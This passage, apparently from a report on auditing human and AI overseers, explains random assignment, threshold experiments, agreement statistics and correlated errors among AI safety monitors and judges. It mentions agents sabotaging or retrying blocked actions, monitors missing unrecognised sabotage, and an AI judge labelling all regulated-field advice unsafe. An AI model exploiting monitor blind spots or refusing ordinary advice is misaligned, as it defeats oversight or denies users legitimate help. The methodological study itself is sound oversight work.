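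Without random assignment, auditors have to match cases on whatever the log records. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this for 22,361 bail decisions in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, the same magistrate made the same ruling about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. Some of that disagreement may come from differences between the cases. For each magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions fitted none of the simple rules that best described the rest. The researchers checked a sample of these by hand and traced every one to a data error, charges in another county, or hearing details missing from the data. Random assignment would spread such details evenly across magistrates.

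### Measuring disparate impact in New York bail decisions

Arnold and colleagues used quasi-random assignment to look for bias as well as inconsistency. They studied 595,186 cases that 268 bail judges decided in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. The researchers' measure of disparate impact compares defendants with the same ground truth, which is whether they would miss a court date or be arrested again if released (here called "misconduct potential").

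Nobody knows the misconduct potential of a defendant who stayed in jail. Arnold and colleagues realised that they did not need it for each person, only the average for each group. Let $R$ be the share of a group that judges release, $m$ the misconduct rate among those released, and $\mu$ the rate that would occur if judges released everyone. The release rates for the two kinds of defendant are then

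$$\text{no misconduct potential: } \frac{R(1-m)}{1-\mu} \qquad \text{misconduct potential: } \frac{Rm}{\mu}$$

The court data contain $R$ and $m$, so only $\mu$ is missing. The table shows the results of applying these formulas to the citywide averages, using Arnold and colleagues' preferred estimates of $\mu$.

| Per 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 767 | 695 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 204 | 231 |
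| Released and did not | 563 | 464 |
| Would commit misconduct if all were released (estimate) | 346 | 436 |
| Would not (estimate) | 654 | 564 |
| Release rate without misconduct potential | 563 / 654 = 86% | 464 / 564 = 82% |
| Release rate with misconduct potential | 204 / 346 = 59% | 231 / 436 = 53% |

White defendants had an advantage of 3.8 points among people who would have behaved well and 6.0 points among those who would not. About 39% of all defendants were in the second group, so the weighted average is 4.7 points, out of a raw gap of 7.2.

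The published estimate also adjusts for the courtroom and the time of the hearing, because judges were randomly assigned only within a given courtroom and time. This adjustment reduces the raw gap to 6.8 points, of which 4.2 points (62%) were disparate impact and 2.6 were omitted-variable bias from the difference in average risk. Arnold and colleagues estimated that 87% of the judges released Black defendants less often than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. In the raw comparison, the figure was 96%.

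### Estimating average risk from lenient judges

We could find $\mu$ from the records of a judge who released everyone. With random assignment, that judge's defendants would be typical, so their misconduct rate would be the average risk for the whole group. No judge in New York released everyone, but several came fairly close.

Suppose 20% of released defendants commit misconduct when judges release 70% of defendants, 24% when they release 80%, and 28% when they release 90%. The misconduct rate rises because more lenient judges release riskier people. A straight line through these points reaches 32% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate of $\mu$. Arnold and colleagues did this separately for white and Black defendants, using three kinds of line.

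| Method | Average risk, white | Average risk, Black | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local line, weighted towards nearby judges | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

They used the local line for their main results because it gave the smallest estimate of discrimination.

Comparing lenient and strict judges also makes it possible to isolate marginal cases, which the ordinary outcome test cannot do. In the invented figures, judges who release 800 of 1,000 defendants see 192 commit misconduct, and judges who release 900 see 252. The extra 100 defendants account for 60 cases of misconduct, a rate of 60%, which is far above the average for everyone released. If these marginal defendants are riskier in one group than in another, judges are requiring less evidence of danger to detain members of the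 other group.

In New York, Arnold and colleagues estimated misconduct rates of 65% for marginal white defendants and 58% for marginal Black defendants, which suggests racial bias against Black defendants. The difference is 7.4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.8, so the evidence of racial bias is borderline and much weaker than the evidence of disparate impact. They also found that some of the disparate impact came from statistical discrimination, which can arise even when judges predict accurately.

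### Strictness and skill

The calculation for marginal defendants assumes that lenient judges release everyone whom strict judges release, plus some more. That would be true if judges ranked defendants in the same order and differed only in where they drew the line. But in New York, judges with similar release rates had quite different misconduct rates among the people they released, and formal tests decisively rejected a common ranking. Arnold and colleagues therefore used a model in which judges could also differ in how well they judged risk.

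*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2023) develops a similar approach for radiologists who look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. It allows doctors to differ in skill as well as preferences, whereas researchers had usually assumed that only preferences explained why doctors diagnose at different rates. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, radiologists consider missing a diagnosis worse than treating a healthy patient, so less skilled radiologists diagnose more people.

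An invented example with two reviewers shows why. Each receives 1,000 randomly assigned cases, of which 100 are violations, and flags every case with an estimated risk of at least 10%. That threshold makes sense if missing a violation is as bad as nine false flags. The second reviewer is worse at telling violations from innocent cases, but the two are otherwise identical. The figures assume the same bell-shaped distributions of evidence as the earlier comparison of thresholds.

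| | More skilled reviewer | Less skilled reviewer | Less skilled reviewer, told to flag 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 93 | 77 | 60 |
| Violations missed | 7 | 23 | 40 |
| Innocent cases flagged | 60 | 204 | 93 |
| All flags | 153 | 281 | 153 |

The less skilled reviewer flags almost twice as many cases and still misses more violations. An auditor who saw only the flag rates would probably call this reviewer too strict, but the two reviewers have the same threshold. Making the less skilled reviewer flag cases at the same rate as the other would prevent 111 false flags but cause 17 more missed violations. If each missed violation is as bad as nine false flags, this would do more harm than good. Giving the reviewer training or better evidence would help more than a quota.

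With random assignment, the auditor can check for differences in skill if violations among passed cases eventually come to light. A reviewer who is merely stricter should miss fewer violations than a more lenient colleague. One who flags more cases and also misses more must be less skilled, unless the difference is due to chance. Often the data only narrow skill and strictness to a range of possible combinations, so Chan and colleagues describe both as only "partially identified".

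### Detecting prediction mistakes

Overseers who are equally strict and equally skilled might still all predict badly. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compares New York bail judges with an algorithm that predicted misconduct. The comparison is difficult because the algorithm might release people whom the judges had jailed, and the records don't show how those people would have behaved if released. This is called the selective labels problem.

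Random assignment solves part of this problem. In the invented bail figures, lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 defendants, so the outcomes of those 900 are known. The algorithm can choose 100 of them to detain, to match the stricter judges' release rate. If 80 of those 100 had committed misconduct, 172 cases would remain, compared with 192 for the stricter judges, with the same number of people in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate the outcomes for defendants whom even lenient judges detained.

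They found that the algorithm predicted failures to appear in court better than the judges did, and that using it could have reduced both jailing and racial disparities. They also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, which indicated that judges treated "noise" as useful information.

Researchers can sometimes detect a judge's systematic mistakes even if the judge cares about more than failure to appear, or sees something in court that the data omit. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, set out the conditions under which this is possible and derived a statistical test. A judge with accurate predictions and a single risk threshold would release only people below it and detain only people above it. The average risk of released defendants with one kind of record should therefore never exceed the average risk of detained defendants with another,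 even if the judge has extra information.

Suppose a judge releases some defendants who have several old warrants, and half of them fail to appear. The same judge detains 30 of every 100 defendants who have no old warrants, and 8 of the 70 released fail to appear. Other judges, who receive the same mix of cases, release 95 of every 100 defendants without old warrants, and 12 fail to appear. If all 100 were released, between 12 and 17 would fail to appear, depending on the 5 whom the other judges detained. So between 4 and 9 of the 30 people whom the first judge detained would have failed to appear, which is at most 30%. Unless these differences are due to chance, no single risk threshold can justify releasing people with a 50% risk while detaining people with a risk of 30% or less.

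The judge could still have a reason to use different thresholds for the two kinds of defendant, in which case the pattern would not prove a mistake. An auditor must decide in advance which characteristics could legitimately change the threshold. For an overseer of AI agents, severity clearly could, since a reviewer might reasonably flag a 5% chance of sabotage and pass a 30% chance of a formatting violation. The language of the request should not change the threshold, so the test could compare flags on actions of similar potential severity that were requested in two different languages.

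### How well the assumptions hold

New York's judges rotated between courtrooms and shifts, and most defendants came before a judge soon after arrest, so police and lawyers had little chance to pick one. But judges could ask for certain days, so the researchers compared judges only within the same courtroom, shift, day of the week and month. They dropped 191,647 cases in which the comparison group was too small or lacked enough variety. They then checked whether defendants' recorded characteristics predicted how lenient their judge would be. A relationship at least as strong as the one they found would arise by chance about 30% of the time for white defendants and 10% for Black defendants. This is fairly reassuring, because with so many cases even a modest imbalance should have shown up more clearly.

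Even with random assignment, the analysis must assume that judges affect misconduct only by releasing people. Cash bail might violate this assumption by giving released defendants an extra reason to return to court. Studies in similar settings found no separate effect of the bail amount, but Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully test the assumption.

They tested the extrapolation on the misconduct predicted by defendants' records, which they could observe for everyone. They estimated the average for all defendants from released defendants alone, then compared it with the true average. The estimate for Black defendants was accurate within its margin of error, and the one for white defendants fell just outside its margin. This is good evidence for the method, although jailed defendants' actual risk could depend on things their records do not show.

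The main conclusion holds without a precise extrapolation. When judges release 90% of defendants, the remaining 10% can add between 0 and 10 percentage points to the average misconduct risk. Using such limits instead of a fitted line, Arnold and colleagues put disparate impact between 4 and 7 points based on judges who release 90%, and between 2 and 9 points based on judges who release 80%. For there to be no disparate impact, Black defendants' average risk would have to be about 17 points higher than white defendants', nearly twice the largest difference they estimated.

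The choice of objective is harder to defend. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, but the main analysis also counted new arrests. Results were similar when only missed court dates counted, and the estimated disparate impact rose to 6.8 points when only arrests for violent crime counted. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. If police were more likely to arrest a Black defendant for the same behaviour, the analysis would have overestimated Black defendants' risk and underestimated the discrimination. The similar result for missed court dates suggests this problem was not severe.

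The results also depend on how defendants are grouped. The main analysis counted Hispanic white defendants as white. When Arnold and colleagues compared non-Hispanic white defendants with everyone else, the disparate impact grew to 11.2 points.

### Random assignment in a review queue

A company can assign cases at random more cleanly than a court can. When a flagged transcript arrives, software can draw a reviewer at random from those on shift and record the draw. If reviewers specialise by language, the software has to draw from those who read the transcript's language, and the auditor should compare those reviewers only with each other.

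Auditors need a record of which reviewer each case was first assigned to, because reviewers may skip cases. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 flags, 20 of them difficult, and the first skips the difficult ones, which then go to the second. The second now has 40 difficult flags among 120 and may look more lenient only because those flags are harder to uphold. An auditor can avoid this error by grouping cases by the reviewer who first received them, regardless of who decided them. Comparing these groups shows the effect of sending a case to each reviewer, including the effect of skipping.

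The queue should usually assign whole accounts rather than single transcripts. If one reviewer suspends an account, a second reviewer will never see what that user would have done next. A reviewer who warns a user but leaves the account open could also prevent later violations, which would make the users that reviewer let through look safer than they were.

The New York method can be used to audit reviewers who decide whether to suspend accounts. The auditor can observe outcomes when an account stays open, just as when a judge releases a defendant, and so can extrapolate from lenient reviewers. The company must be able to detect later violations equally well in both groups.

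When AI monitors only flag cases, reviewers check the flagged cases and ignore the rest, so outcomes are known only for cases the monitor flagged. In the New York bail study, they were known only for defendants the judge released. An auditor of these monitors would therefore have to extrapolate from the strictest monitor to an imaginary one that flags everything. In the running example, the monitor flags 2.58% of group A's actions. Even if another monitor flagged 10%, there would be no sensible way to extrapolate from there to 100%. Extrapolation was possible in the New York study because lenient judges released more than 90% of defendants.

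Random assignment lets an auditor compare two monitors' sensitivity without knowing how many violations occurred. Suppose each monitor receives 10,000 randomly assigned actions from group A, and reviewers confirm 160 of the first monitor's flags and 120 of the second's. Both received about the same number of violations, so the second monitor is about 75% as sensitive as the first, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 95%. If the second monitor is only half as sensitive as the first in group B, it does worse there relative to the first, and a difference in violation rates between the groups wouldn't explain the drop. But the auditor can't tell whether the first monitor is equally sensitive in both groups.

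Estimating absolute sensitivity requires the base rate, and the simplest way to estimate that is to review a random sample of all actions. Because assignment is random, the same sample can be used for every monitor in the queue. If reviewers examined 5,000 random actions from group A and found 100 violations, the base rate would be 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. The first monitor's 160 confirmed flags in 10,000 actions would then imply a sensitivity of 80%, with a range from about 67% to 99%. That range is still wide, and at 50 transcripts a week, people would need nearly two years to review the sample. A company would probably have to use an AI reviewer for much of it and check that reviewer separately.

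If the company has kept the transcripts, it can run every monitor on every action. This is better than random assignment because the auditor sees directly where the monitors disagree. Random assignment is still useful when running every monitor would cost too much or when a monitor's decision changes what happens next, for example by blocking an action.

Neither design can reveal a flaw that all the monitors share. The auditor would find little dispersion and might mistake it for reliability.

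### When there is only one monitor

With only one monitor, the auditor can't tell whether a high flag rate reflects a strict monitor or a high base rate, and can't use a more lenient monitor's cases to fill in missing outcomes. Randomly assigning cases to two copies of the same monitor wouldn't help, because any differences between them would be due to chance.

The company can create its own variation by changing the threshold at random. Suppose it applies the running example's lower threshold (90% sensitivity and a 3% false positive rate) to a random half of accounts, and reviewers check every flag. The extra flags per 10,000 actions would be as follows.

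| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra violations flagged | 20 | 40 |
| Extra innocent actions flagged | 196 | 192 |
| Share of extra flags that are correct | 20 / 216 = 9% | 40 / 232 = 17% |

These are the marginal cases, between the two thresholds. At the original threshold, the monitor passed actions in group B that were nearly twice as risky as those it passed at the same scores in group A. Unlike the overall hit rates of 62% and 77%, this comparison avoids infra-marginality.

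If the monitor records a score for every action, the company can get these figures without changing any live decisions. It can send reviewers a random sample of actions that scored just below the threshold, without telling them the scores. It needs a live experiment only to learn what happens after a flag, such as whether blocking an action makes an agent try another way to do the same thing.

Randomising the threshold doesn't change the order of a monitor's scores, so it can't be used to compare the quality of the monitor's ranking with another monitor's. It also provides no information about violations that score close to zero. For example, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.50 will not catch a type of sabotage that the monitor doesn't recognise at all.

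## Agreement between overseers

Random assignment can show that two reviewers flag cases at different rates, but not whether they would flag the same cases. To find that out, an auditor needs cases that both reviewers judged. The auditor can then measure inter-rater reliability, which is how much they agree, usually corrected for chance agreement.

### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two overseers made the same decision. It is misleadingly high for overseers who rarely flag anything. Two overseers who each flagged a random 2.5% of cases without reading them would agree 95% of the time, because both would pass nearly every case.

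Chance-corrected measures try to remove this effect. Two of them, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, have the same form:

$$\frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_a$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two measures differ only in how they define chance agreement.

Cohen's kappa imagines that each overseer flags cases at random, but at their usual rate. If the two overseers flag shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the cases, then

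$$p_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

The statistician Kilem Gwet assumed instead that overseers guess on only some of the cases, and that they guess less often when nearly every case falls into one category. For AC1, with $\pi$ as the average of the two flag rates,

$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the ratings among the cases. It works for any number of overseers, even if some skipped cases, and on a rating scale it can weight large disagreements more heavily than small ones. For two overseers who make yes-or-no decisions and say yes about equally often, it is almost the same as kappa.

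AC2 extends AC1 to rating scales by giving partial credit to ratings that are close but not identical. *PrivDev* (2026) sets out a common version, in which the distance between the two ratings is divided by the largest possible distance, and the credit is one minus the square of that fraction. On a five-point scale, ratings one point apart get 94% of full credit, ratings two points apart get 75%, and ratings at opposite ends get none.

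### When flags are rare

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 1,000 cases.

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 10 | 15 |
| First reviewer passes | 15 | 960 |

The two overseers agree on 970 of the 1,000 cases, or 97%. Each flags 2.5% of the cases, so kappa's chance agreement is 0.025² + 0.975², or 0.951. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or 0.38 when calculated from unrounded values. AC1's chance agreement is 2 × 0.025 × 0.975, or 0.049, which makes AC1 0.97. Alpha is also 0.38.

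Statisticians call the low value the kappa paradox. When one answer dominates, the agreement expected by chance is so high that even a few disagreements account for most of the remainder, which lowers kappa. If the reviewers had flagged half the cases and still agreed on 97%, kappa and AC1 would both be 0.94. The same gap appears in real ratings in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), where annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases, and their answers had a kappa of 0.41 and an AC1 of 0.85.

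Researchers disagree about which agreement statistic to trust. According to *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), some recommend AC1 for rare categories and small samples because it varies less from sample to sample. Others object that AC1 replaces kappa with a different model of chance rather than fixing it. A useful test for oversight logs is to keep the first reviewer's decisions and replace the second's with those of a useless reviewer.

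| Second reviewer | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 25 cases, 10 of them also flagged by the first | 97% | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Flags 25 cases at random | 95% | 0 | 0.95 |
| Never flags anything | 97.5% | 0 | 0.97 |

AC1 barely distinguishes a working reviewer from one who never flags anything. That is a serious defect if the oversight is meant to find rare violations, and kappa is then better at revealing poor agreement. The auditor should also report the four counts, which show that when one reviewer flags a case, the other flags it only 40% of the time. When flags are rare, kappa is usually close to this rate.

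Kappa is imprecise when there are few flags. In this example, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.56. Kappa also depends on the base rate. Suppose two reviewers independently judge the actions in the running example, each with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. In group A, each flags 258 actions and they share 129 of those flags, for a kappa of 0.49. In group B, where violations are twice as common, each flags 416 and they share 257, for a kappa of 0.60. The reviewers' error rates are the same in both groups, so the higher kappa in group B does not mean they are more reliable there.

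People often translate these numbers into words using a scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the cutoffs were arbitrary. Applying them to AC1 is worse than applying them to kappa, because AC1 tends to be much higher on the same data. The two reviewers above would have "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1.

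### Two readings of a low alpha

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models with 363 adversarial prompts in English and Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers of each language rated how harmful the responses were on a five-point scale, which produced 52,272 ratings. Overall, alpha was 0.53, AC2 was 0.87 and the raters gave exactly the same rating 66% of the time. AC2 can be higher than the rate of exact agreement because it counts close ratings as partial agreement.

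Ford and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the rarity of harmful responses. The results for individual models give this some support. Raters found harm in 11% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 41% from Pixtral Large. They agreed exactly on 83% of Claude's responses and only 52% of Pixtral's, but alpha was about the same for both (0.44 and 0.46).

But rarity is probably not the whole explanation. Alpha was 0.79 among the English raters and 0.67 among the Spanish raters, both well above the overall figure, even though harmful responses were about as rare within each language. The models had answered each prompt separately in the two languages, so the overall figure seems to compare people who read different responses, which would count some differences between responses as disagreement between raters.

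Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, draw the opposite conclusion from a similar pattern. Working for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, they asked six AI models to judge whether chatbot responses were safe. For responses about violence and other obvious harms, the judges agreed 92% of the time and alpha was 0.60. For automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04. The researchers concluded that the judges agreed in this second area because they gave the same common answer, and that their judgments there were unreliable.

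In this case the low alpha reflected a real disagreement about what the rule meant. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled most of the responses in regulated fields unsafe, with the explanation that AI systems shouldn't give advice in those fields. The other judges were more lenient.

High consistency can be just as misleading, because an overseer that approves everything would agree with itself 100% of the time. GPT-4o mini, judging responses it had written, gave every response in this category the same safety verdict in all six languages tested. Its agreement with itself was 100%, but alpha was undefined because the verdicts did not vary.

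### How far AI judges agree with each other and with people

*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three classifiers that companies can use to screen AI outputs: Meta's LlamaGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. The classifiers judged answers to harmful questions from five AI models, some of which were given documents to consult. The kappa between LlamaGuard and WildGuard was 0.66, while ShieldGemma's kappas with the other two were only 0.47 and 0.48.

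The three classifiers flagged similar shares of answers overall, but their flags fell on different subjects.

| Subject of the question | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

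Much of this disagreement may come from the classifiers' different rules. ShieldGemma checked text against four policies, covering dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and none of them clearly covers fraud. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two classifiers flagged it. For fraud, LlamaGuard and WildGuard therefore both had to flag it in practice, so the majority vote was harder to meet than for subjects that all three classifiers covered.

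Agreement can also vary with the people a text is about. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes ran seven AI moderation systems on 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups, as described in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. The systems agreed more about sentences on race, gender and sexual orientation than about those on education, interests and class. Whether a platform removes abuse aimed at the latter groups therefore depends more on which system it uses.

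AI judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 60,000 chatbot responses in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. Eighteen bilingual people checked a sample of 3,000. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.64 between GPT-4o and the human labels and 0.67 between the people. Agreement with GPT-4o was highest in Hindi (0.69) and lowest in Nepali (0.57), though some of that range could reflect different mixes of responses.

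Kappa doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes more often. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also examined 400 of the responses for errors and found that GPT-4o had labelled 33 unsafe ones safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe. Most responses were safe, so the 33 misses are a large share of the unsafe ones. If GPT-4o labelled 18.7% of this sample unsafe, as it did in the full set, it flagged about 75 responses, about 60 of them correctly. It would then have caught about 60 of 93 unsafe responses, or a little under two thirds.

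### Agreement without accuracy

Two overseers can agree perfectly and both be wrong. If a company runs two copies of a monitor that mistakes awkward phrasing for evasion, both copies will wrongly flag the same innocent users, and kappa will be 1. The two independent reviewers in the running example were much more accurate than such a monitor, but their kappa in group A was only 0.49. Low agreement is much more informative than high agreement because it shows that at least one overseer is often wrong, provided each case has a single right answer.

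The usual argument for a panel of judges is that their mistakes will cancel out. This works if the mistakes are independent. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine AI models from seven developers. On the main task, the models read pairs of sentences and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

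For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\phi$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the effective number of independent judges above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than its best member, at 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

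All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Using models from different developers hardly helped, because pairs from different developers had an average correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.44 for pairs from the same developer. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers.

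Kohli found almost the same result, two effective votes, on a separate task with fixed correct answers, in which judges chose the better of two responses. This suggests that the result does not arise only because AI judges read ambiguous sentences differently from most people. None of the tasks was a safety audit, and newer models have since replaced several of the judges, so the exact figure may not apply to safety audits or newer models. Still, a company should not assume that three monitors from three developers provide three independent opinions.

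### Inferring accuracy from disagreement

An auditor can sometimes estimate how accurate overseers are without knowing the right answers. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for this in 1979. It uses the pattern of the overseers' decisions to estimate the base rate and each overseer's error rates together.

A simplified version shows why this can work. Suppose each overseer is equally accurate on violations and innocent cases, and their mistakes are independent. Two overseers with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

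$$A_{12} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

which rearranges to

$$2A_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$$

With three overseers, there are three such equations and three unknowns. Suppose overseers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $(2a_1-1)^2 = 0.64$, so the first overseer is 90% accurate. The same steps give 80% for the second and 70% for the third. An overseer who agrees more with the others must be right more often, because independent mistakes rarely coincide.

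The equations have another solution, in which the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. An auditor has to rule it out by assuming that most overseers do better than chance.

Dawid and Skene's full model allows each overseer a separate sensitivity and specificity, which is essential when violations are rare. The usual fitting method takes the majority vote as a first guess at the truth, estimates each overseer's error rates from it, and then revises the guess by giving more weight to the better overseers. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. With yes-or-no decisions, three overseers are just enough to estimate the model, since there are seven unknowns (the base rate and three pairs of error rates) and seven independent frequencies among the eight possible patterns of flags. Two overseers are too few, since there are then five unknowns and only three independent frequencies.

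The method can fail badly when overseers' mistakes are not independent. Suppose a person is 90% accurate and two AI monitors are each 70% accurate, but the monitors make all the same mistakes. The monitors agree with each other on every case and with the person on 66%. The simplified calculation rates both monitors as 100% accurate and the person as 66% accurate. If the monitors agreed with each other on only 90% of cases, it would still rate them as 95% accurate and the person as 68% accurate. The most accurate overseer gets the lowest rating because the model counts shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

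AI overseers are likely to share mistakes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) lists several reasons, including overlapping training data, training on one another's outputs, and similar alignment methods. Without the independence assumption, the data only narrow each judge's accuracy to a range. In Kohli's main test, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. It did slightly better than the vote on one of the other three tests, but the gain was far too small to make up for the correlated errors.

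More sophisticated models can allow for some correlation, but the auditor has to know or assume which overseers share mistakes. A more dependable remedy is to check a random sample of cases carefully enough to establish the right answer. The sample should include some cases on which every overseer agreed, because checking only the disagreements would miss the mistakes that all the overseers share.

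### Disagreement as error or as information

So far, we have assumed that when overseers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. That is reasonable when the question is whether an agent deleted a file without permission, but less clearly so when it is whether an image is harmful, since people may have good reasons to answer differently.

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people of varied gender, age and ethnicity to rate AI-generated images from 0 to 4 for harm. Each person rated both how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

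| Raters | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |

The researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images to check whether women gave higher ratings because so many of the sexual images showed women, but the difference between men's and women's patterns of ratings hardly changed. Removing 200 images related to race or nationality also hardly changed the gap between white and non-white raters. If these are stable differences in how people experience images, a majority vote among mostly white, male raters would systematically understate the harm to others, and training those raters to agree would only hide the problem.

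The differences are modest, though, at most about a tenth of the scale, and they depend on the question. When the question is about others rather than the rater, the gap between men and women shrinks from 0.21 points to 0.08, and the gap between Black and white raters shrinks from 0.39 to 0.19. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from raters answering for themselves, and a clearer question could reduce it without discarding anyone's ratings.

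The raters' comments show other ambiguities. Some raters judged the text prompt as well as the image, although their instructions were to concentrate on the image. Some saw a distorted face as a sign of pain, while others saw it as a technical flaw. Some found red paint on a sleeping man violent because it looked like blood. A company could settle many of these questions by rewriting its instructions, but it would have to read the disagreements to find them.

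In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings do not express a real opinion. They looked for raters who had judged the same or equivalent material more than once. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0 for harm, although the requests differed only in wording. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

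The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the others, and dropping the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. Part of the difference may arise simply because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so dropping inconsistent raters may also select for strict ones. The researchers say it is unknown whether such filtering would improve the AI models trained on the ratings.

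The two studies are compatible. Groups can differ in their average ratings even if individuals within every group are inconsistent, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. An auditor needs repeated ratings of the same cases to distinguish inconsistency from differences in standards. If a rater gives the same case very different scores on different days, much of that rater's disagreement with others is noise. If two raters each repeat their own scores but differ from each other, they are applying different standards.

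Repetition doesn't show why two raters' standards differ. One may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative and the other to mean comforting, in which case they are answering different questions rather than disagreeing about the same one. An auditor would have to ask them for their reasons.

For most oversight, it is sensible to treat stable disagreement as information about the rule and unstable disagreement as error. Once a company has decided what its rule means, it can fairly expect overseers to apply it the same way. But it should know who disagrees and why before it decides, and it can't learn this from a log that stores only the majority verdict.

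### What a log needs

Because most oversight logs contain one decision per case, a company that wants to measure agreement has to send some cases to a second overseer. The second overseer must not see the first one's decision, or the result will partly measure deference. The log should record the two decisions separately under the same case number, along with the version of the rule that each overseer applied.

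When flags are rare, deliberately including more flagged cases in the shared sample gives a more precise estimate of agreement than choosing cases purely at random. In the earlier example, 1,000 double reviews produced ten shared flags and an interval for kappa of 0.21 to 0.56. Suppose the company has 100,000 cases, of which the first reviewers flagged 2,500. It could send 250 of the flagged cases and 750 of the others for a second review, then weight the results to match the full log. With the same underlying rates of agreement, the interval would narrow to about 0.30 to 0.47 for the same amount of work. However, second reviewers who see ten times the usual share of flagged cases may start to decide differently.

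At Anthropic's pace of about 50 human reviews a week, even 1,000 second reviews would take 20 weeks. A company could start with a few dozen, which would probably reveal an ambiguous rule long before there were enough reviews to estimate kappa precisely.

A smaller set of cases should go back to the same overseer after enough time for a person to forget them. Some should return unchanged and others reworded with the same meaning. The unchanged cases measure how much an overseer's decisions vary when the case stays the same, though the time of day or the preceding case may account for some of that variation. The reworded cases show whether the overseer is responding to the wording instead of the content.

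Running an AI monitor is cheap enough that a company could run it ten times on every borderline transcript and store all ten scores.

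## Circumstances that should not affect a decision

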